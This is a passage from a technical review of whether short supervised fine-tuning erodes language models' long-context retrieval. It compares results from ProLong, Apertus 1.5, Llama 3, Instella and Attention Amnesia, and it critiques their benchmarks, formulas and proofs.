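Gao and colleagues partially tested the effect of SFT while developing ProLong. They varied the share of long documents in 5 billion tokens of context extension and scored the models before and after SFT, at 32K and 64K. Before SFT, models trained on high shares of long documents did best on recall and on questions over retrieved passages. After SFT on UltraChat, scores on the same tasks fell sharply as that share rose. They suspect that a model trained only on long documents is a poor starting point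 for ordinary SFT. If so, whether short tuning does harm depends partly on the short text mixed into context extension. The SFT comparisons don't include a separate score for the final ProLong base model.

In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) extended the context window of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 128K tokens to 1M, 2M and 4M, using a billion tokens of continued pretraining for each version. They then tuned each version on 100,000 general, mathematical and coding examples, all shorter than 8K tokens. The tuned models, called UltraLong, found a hidden passkey every time at every length up to their limits. On RULER, averaged over lengths up to 1M, they scored 78 to 79, against 61 for the original Llama.

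Llama 3.1 never had a 1M window, so this comparison is again with a model that lacks the relevant extension. The starting model's own instruction tuning also included synthetic long examples, and some of what it learned from them may have persisted. In their experiments on context extension, Xu, Ping and colleagues list two checkpoints without "Instruct" in their names. These look like the 1M and 2M models before SFT, though the authors do not say so.

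The published RULER scores for these checkpoints are running averages, which hide changes at the longest inputs. If $A_6$ is the average over RULER's six usual lengths up to 128K, and $A_8$ the average once 256K and 512K are added, the mean score at those two lengths is

$$\frac{8A_8 - 6A_6}{2}$$

The same subtraction isolates the score at 1M. The results, accurate to about a point, are as follows.

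| Input length | 1M model, before SFT | After | 2M model, before SFT | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128K | 85.6 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| 256K and 512K | 72.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 65.8 |
| 1M | 63.3 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 62.2 |

If the checkpoints are what they appear to be, short SFT changed scores little up to 128K and lowered them by about 6 points at 256K and 512K. The calculation also assumes that each average weights its lengths equally. The same method gives sensible scores elsewhere: about 4 for ProLong at 1M, twice its maximum length, and about 8 for the original Llama at 256K and 512K. A score of 66 is still a large gain over the original Llama's 8. Tuning appears to have helped on InfiniteBench, a mix of synthetic and realistic long tasks, where the 1M model's score rose from 26.3 to 32.1.

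*Shuffle the Context* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern at a smaller scale, in a cleaner comparison. The researchers extended Qwen-3-4B to a context window of 256K tokens with several training methods, then tuned each version for one pass over Tulu 3, the successor to Tulu v2. Their method processes each sequence twice, the second time with the position numbers shifted upward after a random point, and penalises any difference between the two sets of predictions. They compared it with standard training; LongCE, which gives more weight to tokens that benefit from distant text; and PoSE, which trains directly on shifted positions.

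| Method of context extension | RULER 128K, before and after SFT | RULER 256K, before and after | HELMET 128K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5, 75.5 | 67.0, 64.4 | 51.8, 52.6 |
| LongCE | 76.9, 77.0 | 68.0, 65.9 | 52.9, 53.4 |
| PoSE | 75.5, 76.2 | 65.5, 63.9 | 51.8, 52.5 |
| Shifted positions, two passes | 77.5, 77.3 | 68.1, 66.9 | 53.0, 53.5 |
| Two passes plus LongCE | 77.5, 78.7 | 69.0, 67.2 | 53.6, 54.0 |

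The gains from Li and colleagues' method survived SFT, as they report. At 256K, the combined method's lead over standard training grew from 1.9 to 2.7 points, but all five versions scored between 1.2 and 2.6 points lower than before SFT. At 128K, they held steady or improved slightly. Test noise is unlikely to explain the drop at 256K, since repeated evaluations of the group's Llama models varied by only about 0.1 points. Variation between SFT runs remains a possible cause, because each version had only one run. Li and colleagues do not report the lengths of the Tulu 3 examples, so it is unclear how short the tuning data was.

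A small, uniform weakening of attention would cause losses like these at the longest inputs first. Suppose the relevant token outscores every other token by a margin of 13, and SFT reduces that margin to 12. The token's share of the weight, under the attention formula given earlier, falls from 99.6 to 99.0 percent in a conversation of 1,670 tokens and from 63 to 38 percent at 262,144 tokens. Neither group measured these margins, so this is only one possible explanation.

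## The view that short instruction data undoes long-input ability

The losses in the previous section were small. At 256K tokens, SFT lowered the scores of Li and colleagues' models by one to three points, and those of what appear to be the UltraLong checkpoints by about six. Other developers have seen long-input ability almost disappear during SFT. In their account, context extension teaches a model to use distant text, but short conversations give it no practice in doing so, and enough training on them weakens the ability. A base model could then find the notice period in a 100,000-token lease, while the assistant made from it could not. These developers propose training on long examples during SFT or straight after it.

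### The fall in Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 provides the strongest evidence for this view, because Xu and colleagues ran the same two benchmarks after each training stage, at both model sizes. The table gives RULER scores at 256K tokens, the full context window, and HELMET scores at 128K, the longest input HELMET covers.

| After this stage | 8B, RULER 256K | 8B, HELMET 128K | 70B, RULER 256K | 70B, HELMET 128K |
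|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context extension | 54.8 | 36.5 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 8.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.7 |
| Long-context SFT | 44.9 | 21.1 | 43.9 | 35.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 19.7 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Preference training | 50.4 | 23.1 | 45.6 | 42.1 |
| Charter alignment (8B only) | 50.5 | 23.1 | | |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the 8B model's RULER score from 54.8 to 8.3. RULER averages 13 tasks, so a model with a perfect score on one task and zero on the other twelve would score 7.7. Xu and colleagues report that short-context scores were unaffected. The 70B model lost nearly as much on RULER, although its HELMET score fell far less.

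Base models follow requests poorly, so comparing one with a tuned model usually favours the tuned model. Apertus still scored lower on both benchmarks after tuning, so the damage to its use of long inputs may be larger than the table shows.

The SFT stage was also very large. The last step of context extension used between 50 and 63 billion tokens, of which about 22 billion came from long documents and synthetic long tasks. SFT then trained the 8B model on 159 billion tokens in sequences of 16,384 tokens, over about 37,900 updates. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed at its peak for the rest of the stage.

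These results show that this SFT stage caused the damage, but not that the length of its examples was responsible. Xu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on similar data with longer examples. Image examples supplied most of the 8B model's SFT tokens, so training mainly on images may have caused some of the loss in text retrieval. Many examples also contained reasoning traces, which accompanied between 62 and 88 percent of prompts in the four mathematics sources that Xu and colleagues filtered by difficulty.

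The traces matter because Xu and colleagues explain the damage by saying that short-context SFT biases attention toward local patterns. They cite *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, which found such damage only after SFT on reasoning traces. Tuning the same two hybrid models on Tulu 3, an ordinary instruction set, mostly kept long-range retrieval steady and often improved it. The paper therefore supports the Apertus explanation only in part, and it studied a different architecture.

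A software fault adds some doubt about the exact scores. The tool that converted Apertus checkpoints for evaluation silently dropped the setting that scales position encodings, so converted models performed worse than the originals. Xu and colleagues list this among the incidents of the pretraining run but do not say which checkpoints it affected. If it affected all of them, it would have lowered the base model's score too, and could hardly explain why scores fell and then recovered. It could explain that pattern if it affected only the SFT checkpoints, but nothing in their account suggests that it did.

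### The repair stage

Xu and colleagues responded by adding a stage of long-context SFT at the full length of 262,144 tokens, a design they took from Qwen 2.5 and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Short examples supplied most of the tokens, and long image and audio examples supplied nearly all the rest. Each model kept its learning rate from the main SFT stage. The 8B model trained for 4,200 updates, or about 35 billion tokens, and the 70B model for 2,700 larger updates, or about 45 billion tokens. They then tested several checkpoints across input lengths and kept the best, which slightly inflates the reported recovery.

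The share of the loss that the stage recovered is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{repaired}} - S_{\text{SFT}}}{S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{SFT}}}$$

where each $S$ is a score from the table. On RULER at 256K, $R$ is 79 percent for the 8B model and 82 percent for the 70B. The 8B model was still 9.9 points below its base version when the stage ended, and even the released model is 4.3 points below it.

RULER scores may overstate how well this repair works, because most of the long text in the mixture consists of word-counting and planted-fact questions, which closely resemble ten of RULER's 13 tasks.

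But the model had already practised these tasks during the four steps of context extension, which included about 20.6 billion tokens of synthetic tasks from the same generator, 60 times as many as the repair stage. That practice presumably raised the base model's RULER score too, so the comparison between the base and repaired models is fairer than it first seems. The jump from 8.3 to 44.9 is more suspect, because some of it could come from practising familiar tasks again.

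HELMET is a better check because most of its categories look less like the training tasks. At 128K, the 8B model recovered 95 percent of its RULER loss but only 45 percent of its HELMET loss. The 70B model had a smaller HELMET loss and recovered 74 percent of it. The repair was therefore real, but in the 8B model it restored lookup and counting much better than summarization, re-ranking and other tasks. Scoring could also explain part of the gap. In three of HELMET's settings, Xu and colleagues replaced the usual language-model judge with ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference, so a change in the length or style of answers can change the score.

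It is also unclear which data restored the model's long-input ability. RULER consists entirely of text, but text and tool-use examples made up only about 3 percent of the long tokens in the mixture. Either a few thousand long text examples were enough, or training on long examples with images and recordings also improved performance on text. Xu and colleagues did not train versions that left out one kind or the other. Additional short data probably did not cause the recovery, since the model had already trained on 159 billion tokens of it before the ability declined.

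The speed of the recovery suggests that SFT had not completely erased the ability. Context extension used about 90 billion tokens of long documents, synthetic tasks and other added material, on top of replayed pretraining data, while the repair stage used about 11 billion tokens of long examples. If the 8B model had needed to learn long-range retrieval from scratch, an eighth of the material would probably not have restored most of its RULER score. This is an inference from the token counts, and nobody has checked it by examining the model's attention at each stage.

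### Llama 3 and other finished models

Meta reported the same problem two years earlier. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), applying the existing SFT recipe with only short data caused "significant regressions in long-context capabilities from pre-training". The team used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate synthetic long examples, which covered questions about long documents, summaries, and reasoning over code repositories. For one code task, the team parsed Python files to identify which files depended on others. Mixing 0.1 percent of this long data into the short data gave the best balance of performance on short and long benchmarks.

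The section that reports this gives no scores, so the size of the regression is unknown. It also doesn't specify whether the 0.1 percent refers to examples or tokens. If it refers to examples, and a long example has 50 times as many tokens as a short one, the long data would make up nearly 5 percent of the tokens. Even so, the remedy was far smaller than the one for Apertus, where long examples made up 31 percent of an extra stage. Meta added its long data to the SFT mixture from the start, so its model may never have lost as much long-input ability.

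Xu and colleagues also tested base and finished versions of other developers' models. The table shows four pairs, each at the longest input in their tests that the model supports.

| Model | Input length | RULER, base and finished | HELMET, base and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 128K | 78.8, 60.9 | 44.1, 33.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Ai2) | 64K | 62.4, 26.1 | 39.7, 26.8 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 64K | 55.5, 59.6 | 37.3, 23.8 |
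| Apertus 1.0 70B | 64K | 57.3, 69.4 | 37.7, 30.9 |

HELMET scores fell in all four pairs, by between 7 and 14 points. RULER scores fell in only two, and the previous Apertus 70B gained 12 points. These comparisons combine every stage between the base model and the release, so they can't isolate the effect of short SFT. The OLMo result is particularly hard to interpret because the finished model also lost 27 points on RULER at 8K, which suggests that input length isn't the only problem. Gemma fits the view better because its RULER score rose slightly at 8K but dropped by 18 points at 128K. Some loss of long-input ability after pretraining seems to be common, but a collapse as large as Apertus 1.5's is not typical of these models.

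### Instella against ProLong

*Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of 3-billion-parameter models from the chip maker AMD. Liu, Wu and colleagues report that their synthetic long instruction data "notably improves performance on long-context tasks". They explicitly disagree with Gao and colleagues, who found in ProLong that every share of synthetic long data they tested left the average score below that of UltraChat alone.

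Instella-Long, the long-context model from Liu and colleagues, follows ProLong in many respects. They started from an instruction-tuned model with a 4K window and extended the window by training on 40 billion tokens of ProLong's data, half in sequences of up to 64K and half in sequences of up to 256K. SFT used a billion tokens, as ProLong's did, but 60 percent of them came from long examples and 40 percent from short ones. UltraChat was the largest source of short examples.

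Liu and colleagues built the long examples in two ways. For books, they kept between 8K and 128K tokens of each text, and a Qwen 2.5 model wrote a question and answer about a randomly chosen passage of 2K to 8K tokens. They placed the question and answer at the end of the whole text, so that Instella had to find the passage. For research papers and web pages, the same model wrote questions about individual short documents. Liu and colleagues then joined documents to a total length of about 128K tokens and kept one question about one of the documents.

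The resulting model, Instella-Long, averages 52.7 on seven HELMET datasets, with inputs of up to 128K tokens. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scores 51.7, Google's Gemma-3-4B 47.7 and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B 59.2. At lengths of 8K to 32K, which fit within Qwen2.5-3B's context window, Instella-Long averages 68.7 and Qwen2.5-3B 65.9. Scores on short tasks fell slightly, from 71.4 to 68.8 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and from 58.9 to 57.4 on the MMLU knowledge test.

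These are respectable scores for a small model trained on public data, but they don't test the claim about long examples, because the HELMET evaluation includes only the finished model and no version tuned on short data alone. Gao and colleagues published scores for five different shares of synthetic long data, so ProLong has the better-documented result on whether such data helps.

Gao and colleagues offered two explanations for results like this one, too little context extension and too much short tuning. Instella weakens both because Liu and colleagues used as many tokens as ProLong at both stages. If their long data did help, the reason must be something else, such as the smaller model, the better question writer or the way they built the examples.

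### Gains from short preference training and reinforcement learning

Apertus 1.5 used no long documents in the training stages after SFT, yet the 8B model's RULER score at 256K rose by 3.9 points during reinforcement learning and by another 1.6 during preference training. The 70B model gained 1.1 and 0.6 points in the same stages. If training on short data were harmful in itself, these scores should have fallen. Xu and colleagues conclude that gains on short contexts carry over to long ones.

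The HELMET scores only partly support that conclusion. At 128K, reinforcement learning lowered them by 1.4 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B. Preference training then raised them by 3.4 and 7.4 points, which took the 70B model above its base version. Each model went through each stage only once, so changes of about a point may be due to chance. The firmest finding is that, unlike SFT, neither stage seriously harmed performance on long inputs.

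Two other groups report the same about preference training. Liu and colleagues applied DPO to Instella-Long using data of at most 2K tokens and found that performance on long tasks continued to improve, but they don't give scores from before and after. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO on only short data did not hurt long-context performance as long as the SFT model was already good at long tasks. Meta therefore kept its DPO data short and added long examples only to SFT.

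A model's score on long inputs can rise without the model getting better at finding distant text. During preference training, the 8B Apertus model gained 7.4 points on HELMET at 8K, more than twice its gain at 128K, so much of the improvement was probably in how it answers. The share of degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, also fell, from 1.7 to 0.6 percent for the 8B model and from 10.6 to 3.3 percent for the 70B. A model that finds the right clause in a lease but then repeats itself until it runs out of space gets no credit for finding it, so reducing repetition alone raises the score. The 70B model fits this explanation less well, because it gained more at 128K than at 8K.

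### Why the later stages might differ from SFT

The only explanation that any of the three groups offers is the amount of training. Meta's team suspects that DPO did no harm because it involved fewer updates than SFT. The Apertus recipe allows a rough comparison. Common optimizers rescale each update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate $\eta_t$, and the sum

$$D = \sum_t \eta_t$$

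is then a crude guide to how far training can move a model's weights. For the 8B model, $D$ is about 2.25 in the main SFT stage and 0.0024 in preference training, where the learning rate was lower and changed over the run. SFT could therefore move the weights roughly 900 times as far. The true ratio may be quite different, since updates can cancel out and the optimizers may not be the same.

Results from the two Apertus models give this explanation mixed support. The 70B model took fewer SFT steps at a lower learning rate, so its $D$ was about 0.09, a twenty-fifth of the 8B model's. It lost 9 points on HELMET at 128K, while the 8B model lost 28. On RULER at 256K, however, it lost 39 points, nearly as many as the 8B model's 46.5. Gentler training may have preserved the model's ability on moderately long inputs but not on the longest ones, or the larger model may be more robust.

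The training objective could matter as well. SFT pushes the model toward text that someone else wrote. DPO compares a preferred answer $y_w$ with a rejected one $y_l$, and for a given prompt its basic loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from the start of the stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Once the model favours the better answer sufficiently more than the frozen copy does, the loss is close to zero and the pair hardly changes the weights. That could leave long-range attention mostly intact, but none of the three groups has tested this.

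A related conjecture is that training on a model's own answers does less harm to long-input ability, because those answers are already close to what the model would write. Reinforcement learning works this way, and so did all of the preference training for the 8B Apertus model. But the 70B Apertus model also learned from a fixed set of answers by 24 other models, and Instella's preference data was a fixed public collection. Neither team saw its model's long-input performance collapse, so training on the model's own answers can't be the only protection.

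The later stages also had an easier starting point, because in all three projects preference training began with a model that had already been through SFT on long examples. Its long-range retrieval may have been more firmly established, or SFT may already have made most of the changes that training on short data would cause. A fairer comparison would start both SFT and preference training from the same extended base model, with equally short data and equally large updates. Until someone runs that comparison, the gains in Apertus and Instella are evidence against the claim that all short training is harmful, but they don't show which feature of SFT causes the harm.

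## The view that the kind of training signal matters more than example length

Apertus 1.5 lost most of its long-range retrieval in SFT but kept it through later stages that also used short text. A third view attributes such differences to how much preceding text the model needs to predict the trained tokens. A token's reach is the length of the shortest stretch of preceding text from which the model can predict it as well as from the whole input. In a worked solution to an equation, most tokens follow from the line above, so their reach may be a few dozen tokens even if the example runs to 16,000. If a 1,000-token lease comes before a question about the notice period, the answer may have a reach of 900 tokens.

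On this view, an example's length only limits how far back in the text it can teach a model to look. The lease is therefore better practice for long inputs than the equation, though it is a sixteenth as long. The needle experiments by Zhu, Chen and colleagues fit this view. Training examples with 1,000 tokens of distracting text prepared a model for 32K inputs much more reliably than examples with the needle alone.

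### Reasoning traces against ordinary instructions

The most direct evidence comes from *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, which Xinyu Zhou, Boyu Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026. They mainly studied converted hybrid models, which are made by replacing most of a trained transformer's full-attention layers with linear attention and briefly training the result to match the original. Linear attention compresses all preceding text into a fixed-size state, so exact recall of a distant fact depends heavily on the few remaining full-attention layers. Converting the study's HypeNet models took about 2.3 billion tokens, in sequences of at most 16,384 tokens.

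The group tuned these models on two sets of reasoning traces, MiroMind-M1 for mathematics and OpenThoughts-3 for code, and on ordinary instructions from Tulu 3. The paper lists one set of SFT settings per model size, which presumably applies to all three datasets. Each run had 100 updates and used at most 210 million tokens, about a thousandth of the main SFT stage for Apertus.

The table shows scores at 256K tokens on two needle tests, one that hides a number in essays and a harder one that hides a long random identifier. Each cell lists the scores before SFT, after SFT, and after QK-Restore, a repair explained below.

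| Model | SFT data | Number | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-9B | MiroMind-M1 (reasoning) | 67.2, 9.4, 19.6 | 52.0, 22.8, 42.6 |
| HypeNet-9B | OpenThoughts-3 (reasoning) | 67.2, 22.4, 45.0 | 52.0, 40.6, 61.2 |
| HypeNet-9B | Tulu 3 (instructions) | 67.2, 78.4, 78.6 | 52.0, 86.8, 88.2 |
| HypeNet-5B | MiroMind-M1 (reasoning) | 93.4, 83.6, 85.4 | 75.2, 65.4, 76.4 |
| HypeNet-5B | OpenThoughts-3 (reasoning) | 93.4, 89.6, 92.8 | 75.2, 91.4, 79.4 |
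| HypeNet-5B | Tulu 3 (instructions) | 93.4, 93.6, 93.4 | 75.2, 83.8, 85.2 |
| HypeNet-2B | MiroMind-M1 (reasoning) | 56.2, 41.8, 40.8 | 23.4, 10.6, 30.2 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | MiroMind-M1 (reasoning) | 22.2, 11.6, 7.6 | 40.6, 27.8, 34.0 |

Training on reasoning traces lowered 11 of 12 scores, while training on Tulu 3 lowered none of its four. Short examples are an unlikely explanation, because the data that lowered scores probably had the longer examples. The paper gives no average lengths, but reasoning traces are usually much longer than ordinary instruction examples.

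The drop in needle scores can't be mainly due to a change in answering style, such as reasoning at length instead of giving the number. After training on MiroMind-M1, HypeNet-9B's score on the number test rose from 64.2 to 89.0 at 32K but fell from 72.4 to 17.4 at 128K, even though the question is the same at both lengths.

The gains from Tulu 3 should be interpreted more cautiously. Before SFT, HypeNet-9B scored only 53.0 on the identifier test at 32K, almost the same as at 256K, which means much of its weakness had little to do with distance. Tulu 3 raised the 32K score to 96.2, but it may mostly have taught the model to give the identifier when asked, as SFT on short chat data did for the base models of Gao and colleagues.

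Reasoning traces usually hurt these models at the longest inputs, but the type of data does not fully determine the result. In one clear exception, OpenThoughts-3 raised the 5B model's identifier score at 256K from 75.2 to 91.4, and QK-Restore then lowered it to 79.4. The paper's text describes this as a recovery from 75.2 to 79.4, but 75.2 was the score before SFT, not after it.

### How far the gradient reaches

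Zhou and colleagues explain the damage through the gradient on attention scores. Let $e_{ts}$ be the score, before normalization, between the query at position $t$ and the key at an earlier position $s$. The derivative of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{ts}} = a_{ts}\, G_t \cdot (v_s - \bar v_t)$$

Here $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight, $v_s$ is the value at $s$, $\bar v_t$ is the weighted average of values that position $t$ receives, and $G_t$ describes how the loss changes with that average. Training raises the score if more of $v_s$ in the average would lower the loss. The gradient on the score is proportional to $a_{ts}$, so a token with 0.01 percent of the attention gets a hundredth of the gradient of a token with 1 percent, other things equal.

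Let $g(\tau)$ be the average size of this derivative over pairs of positions $\tau$ tokens apart. The paper's main theorem states that

$$g(\tau) \le C' e^{-\tau/W}, \qquad W = \frac{-1}{\log \rho}$$

Several of its assumptions describe the text. Each position in the text has a hidden reasoning state, such as "expanding the bracket", from a finite list. Each state depends only on the previous one, and each token depends only on the state at its own position. Any state can eventually lead to any other, and the sequence does not settle into a fixed cycle, so each state has a stable long-run frequency. The sequence of states looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. At each step, any correlation with an earlier state shrinks to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its previous size, where $\rho$ is below 1.

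The remaining assumptions are about the model. Its gradients and values never exceed fixed sizes $B_G$ and $B_V$, which gives $C' = 2B_GB_V$. Its predictions are also close to the best possible, so for any given context, $G_t$ averages to zero over the tokens that might come next.

The result assumes that reasoning reads the same backwards as forwards. The group concedes that real reasoning does not, but argues that the result keeps its form without this assumption, with a different quantity in place of $\rho$. If the next state depends on several earlier ones, the decay is still exponential but $W$ is larger.

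For an illustrative $W$ of 150 tokens, $\rho$ is about 0.993. The exponential factor is then 0.37 at a distance of 150 tokens, 0.0013 at 1,000 and less than two millionths at 2,000. If the bound holds, lengthening a reasoning example from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens adds almost no training signal at the new distances.

The group checked the pattern on HypeNet-2B and found that gradients fell roughly exponentially with distance. To measure how long text stays related to itself, they also calculated how much more likely than chance a token is to recur at a given distance. The decay length of this excess likelihood was about 172 tokens for reasoning text and 115 for general prose.

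The second measurement is hard to reconcile with the theory. $W$ depends only on how slowly the text's memory fades, so reasoning text should have a longer reach than general text. Zhou and colleagues answer that harm occurs when related tokens lie further apart than the gradient reaches, and that this mismatch is smaller for general text. That may be true, but it does not follow from the theorem. The mismatch also concerns distances of up to about 172 tokens, while the measured retrieval losses occur on inputs of 32K tokens or more.

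### From a weak gradient to lost retrieval

Even a correct bound on distant gradients does not show that training harms long-range attention. If distant pairs contributed no gradient, the loss would neither strengthen nor weaken them directly. Harm arises only if updates from nearby pairs also disrupt distant matches, which is possible because the same query and key projections serve every distance. Those updates could instead leave distant matches unchanged or improve them. The paper's appendix applies the bound to pretraining text as well, so the bound can't by itself explain why reasoning traces do more damage than Tulu 3.

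The published proof also has gaps. It needs to limit the average absolute value of $G_t \cdot v_s$, but it only limits the absolute value of the average. For example, a quantity that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has an average of zero but an average absolute value of one. Under the assumption that $G_t$ averages to zero in any context, the average of $G_t \cdot v_s$ is zero at every distance. The same assumption implies that training pushes no attention score in a consistent direction, which would rule out the drift the theory is supposed to explain.

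The proof then also applies its bound to $G_t \cdot \bar v_t$, which does not contain $s$ and so need not shrink as $s$ moves further away. The measured decay may reflect the weight $a_{ts}$, which the proof drops and which tends to be small for distant tokens. The case against reasoning traces therefore depends on the experiments.

### Putting back the query and key weights

QK-Restore tests the proposed mechanism directly. After SFT, it restores the query and key projections of the full-attention layers from the pre-SFT checkpoint and keeps every other weight from the tuned model, without further training. The idea is that queries and keys determine which tokens the model attends to, and that the value projections, which determine what information it takes from those tokens, can keep what they learned.

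An ablation on HypeNet-2B, tuned on MiroMind-M1, separates the effects of the parts. The table gives the needle scores at 128K and the score on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

| Version of HypeNet-2B | Number | Identifier | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 88.0 | 30.4 | 4.7 |
| After SFT | 48.4 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Queries and keys restored | 83.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Queries only | 79.0 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
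| Keys only | 71.6 | 13.2 | 34.2 |
| Values only | 36.6 | 15.2 | 32.1 |
| Queries and keys frozen during SFT | 76.4 | 23.6 | 33.1 |

Freezing the queries and keys is the more informative test of cause because it changes only what SFT can alter. It prevented about 70 percent of the loss on both needle tests and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. In this model, changes to the queries and keys therefore caused most of the loss, while the gain in mathematics hardly depended on them. The rest of the loss must come from changes elsewhere in the network.

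Restoring the weights after SFT scored about 7 points higher than freezing them on both tests at 128K. Zhou and colleagues infer that the value projections adapt better when SFT can change all the weights. They report only one run of each method, so another run could change the order. Their variant QK-Pro, which changes the tuned query weights as little as possible while reproducing the old match between queries and keys, scored half a point higher on mathematics but 4 to 5 points lower on the needle tests.

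The repair works less well in other models. The most severe case was HypeNet-9B on the number test at 256K, where the repair raised the score from 9.4 to 19.6, recovering 18 percent of the loss. On the identifier test it recovered 68 percent. Jet-Nemotron-2B, a converted hybrid from another group, fell further on the number test, from 11.6 to 7.6. A restored projection receives inputs from layers that SFT has altered, so the old weights may no longer fit the rest of the model.

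Attention maps provide some independent support. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of 32 attention heads attended to closer tokens on average after SFT on MiroMind-M1. The group selected that layer because it had shifted most, so the count is weak evidence about the other layers.

### Ordinary transformers and the Apertus citation

An appendix extends the test, at up to 64K tokens, to three models with full attention in every layer. Two Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their retrieval ability after reasoning SFT. On the identifier test at 64K, the 7B model went from 98.6 to 99.4 and the 3B model from 99.6 to 90.8. Mistral-7B fell from 81.0 to 4.8. The 64K test exceeds its 32K-token window, but its score at 32K also fell, from 99.8 to 65.8.

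Full attention therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid this failure, and the proposed mechanism doesn't clearly explain it. QK-Restore raised Mistral's score at 64K only from 4.8 to 5.4. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak long-context representations in the pretrained model, but that is hard to reconcile with the model's score of 81.0 before SFT. However, they restored only the quarter of layers that matter most for retrieval, so drift in the other layers could still be responsible.

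The gradient measurements also differ. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gradient levelled off at long distances instead of continuing to fall exponentially. The theorem is not limited to hybrids, so this result suggests that its assumptions fail for at least some ordinary transformers.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless applied the finding to short-context SFT in general when they explained the fall in Apertus. Their *Apertus 1.5* report cites "Zhou et al., 2026", which is almost certainly *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, because the report's wording closely matches that paper's abstract. The Tulu 3 results in *Attention Amnesia* are evidence against the broader claim.

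Reasoning traces may still have contributed to that fall, though they accompanied a minority of the image data that dominated the 8B model's SFT. About 11 percent of the 24.8 million examples from Innovator-VL had traces, as did 22 and 5 percent of the examples from two other large sources. An image question with a brief answer may also have a short reach, but nobody has measured it.

### Weighting tokens by the context available to them

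Training on long sequences does not guarantee a long-range training signal, even in continued pretraining. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures each trained token's effective context, which is the number of earlier tokens in the same document that it can attend to. In the paper's 16K training stream, 72.6 percent of the loss came from tokens with an effective context below 4K.

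Some of this comes from packing shorter documents into the same 16K sequence. The rest is unavoidable, because even a document that fills the whole sequence has a quarter of its tokens in the first 4K.

Their method, EXACT, keeps the data and its order but gives more weight to tokens with a long effective context. It sorts tokens into ranges that double in size, such as 4K to 8K and 8K to 16K. Above a threshold, each range $b$ receives the weight

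$$w_b = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{r_b}{\bar r}, \qquad r_b \approx q_b^{-\gamma}$$

where $q_b$ is the range's share of the tokens above the threshold and $\bar r$ is the average of $r_b$ over those tokens. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the tokens above the threshold gain 15 percent on average, and rarer ranges gain more. If three quarters of them lay between 4K and 8K and one quarter beyond, the weights would be about 1.13 and 1.22. In the 16K stream, the share of the loss beyond 4K rises only from 27.4 to 30.3 percent.

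The group trained seven Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with and without this weighting, on 500 million tokens per stage, then applied the same short instruction tuning to both versions. The versions trained with EXACT scored higher in all 28 comparisons on RULER and NoLiMa, a test of finding a hidden sentence that shares no keywords with the question. The gains ranged from about 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B to 16–18 points on RULER for Llama-3.2-3B. Average scores on short tasks hardly changed.

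A further comparison on Llama-3.1-8B isolates the effect of the training signal. The table shows the change in score relative to ordinary training at lengths of 24K to 64K, all longer than the training sequences.

| Which tokens get extra weight | NoLiMa | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Those late in the packed sequence | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Those with long effective context, equally | +5.1 | +1.3 |
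| The same, with more for rarer ranges (EXACT) | +6.5 | +2.1 |

This is good evidence that sequence length is a poor measure of long-range training. The sequences are identical in all four versions, and position within a sequence matters little compared with position within a document. However, the evidence doesn't separate reach from document length, because effective context measures how much text is available for predicting a token, not how much the prediction requires. The tokens that EXACT favours are by definition those deep inside long documents, so its success also supports training on long documents.

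Some of the gain may come from EXACT helping to preserve an ability that ordinary training on 16K sequences weakened. Llama-3.1-8B already had a 128K window before this training, and the main results give no scores for the original models. Zhu, Li and colleagues applied the weighting only in continued pretraining, so its effect in SFT is unknown. With the usual loss masking, all the trained tokens in a chat about a long document have a long effective context, whether or not they depend on that context.

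### Attention dilution during fine-tuning

*FOCUSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's attention while SFT computes the loss. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Models tend to put it on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, which every later token can attend to. Together with a general preference for the beginning and end of the input, sinks leave little attention for the content in between, which the paper calls attention dilution.

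Pei and colleagues measured this on one 4,096-token agent conversation. Under standard SFT, the model's reply tokens put 30.1 percent of their attention on the first five tokens and 13.5 percent on the prompts and tool results. Under their method, FocuSFT, attention to the first five tokens fell to 0.06 percent and attention to the prompts and tool results rose to 41.4 percent. They argue that if the model barely attends to the material that should determine its answer, it can't learn from the gradient to use that material well.

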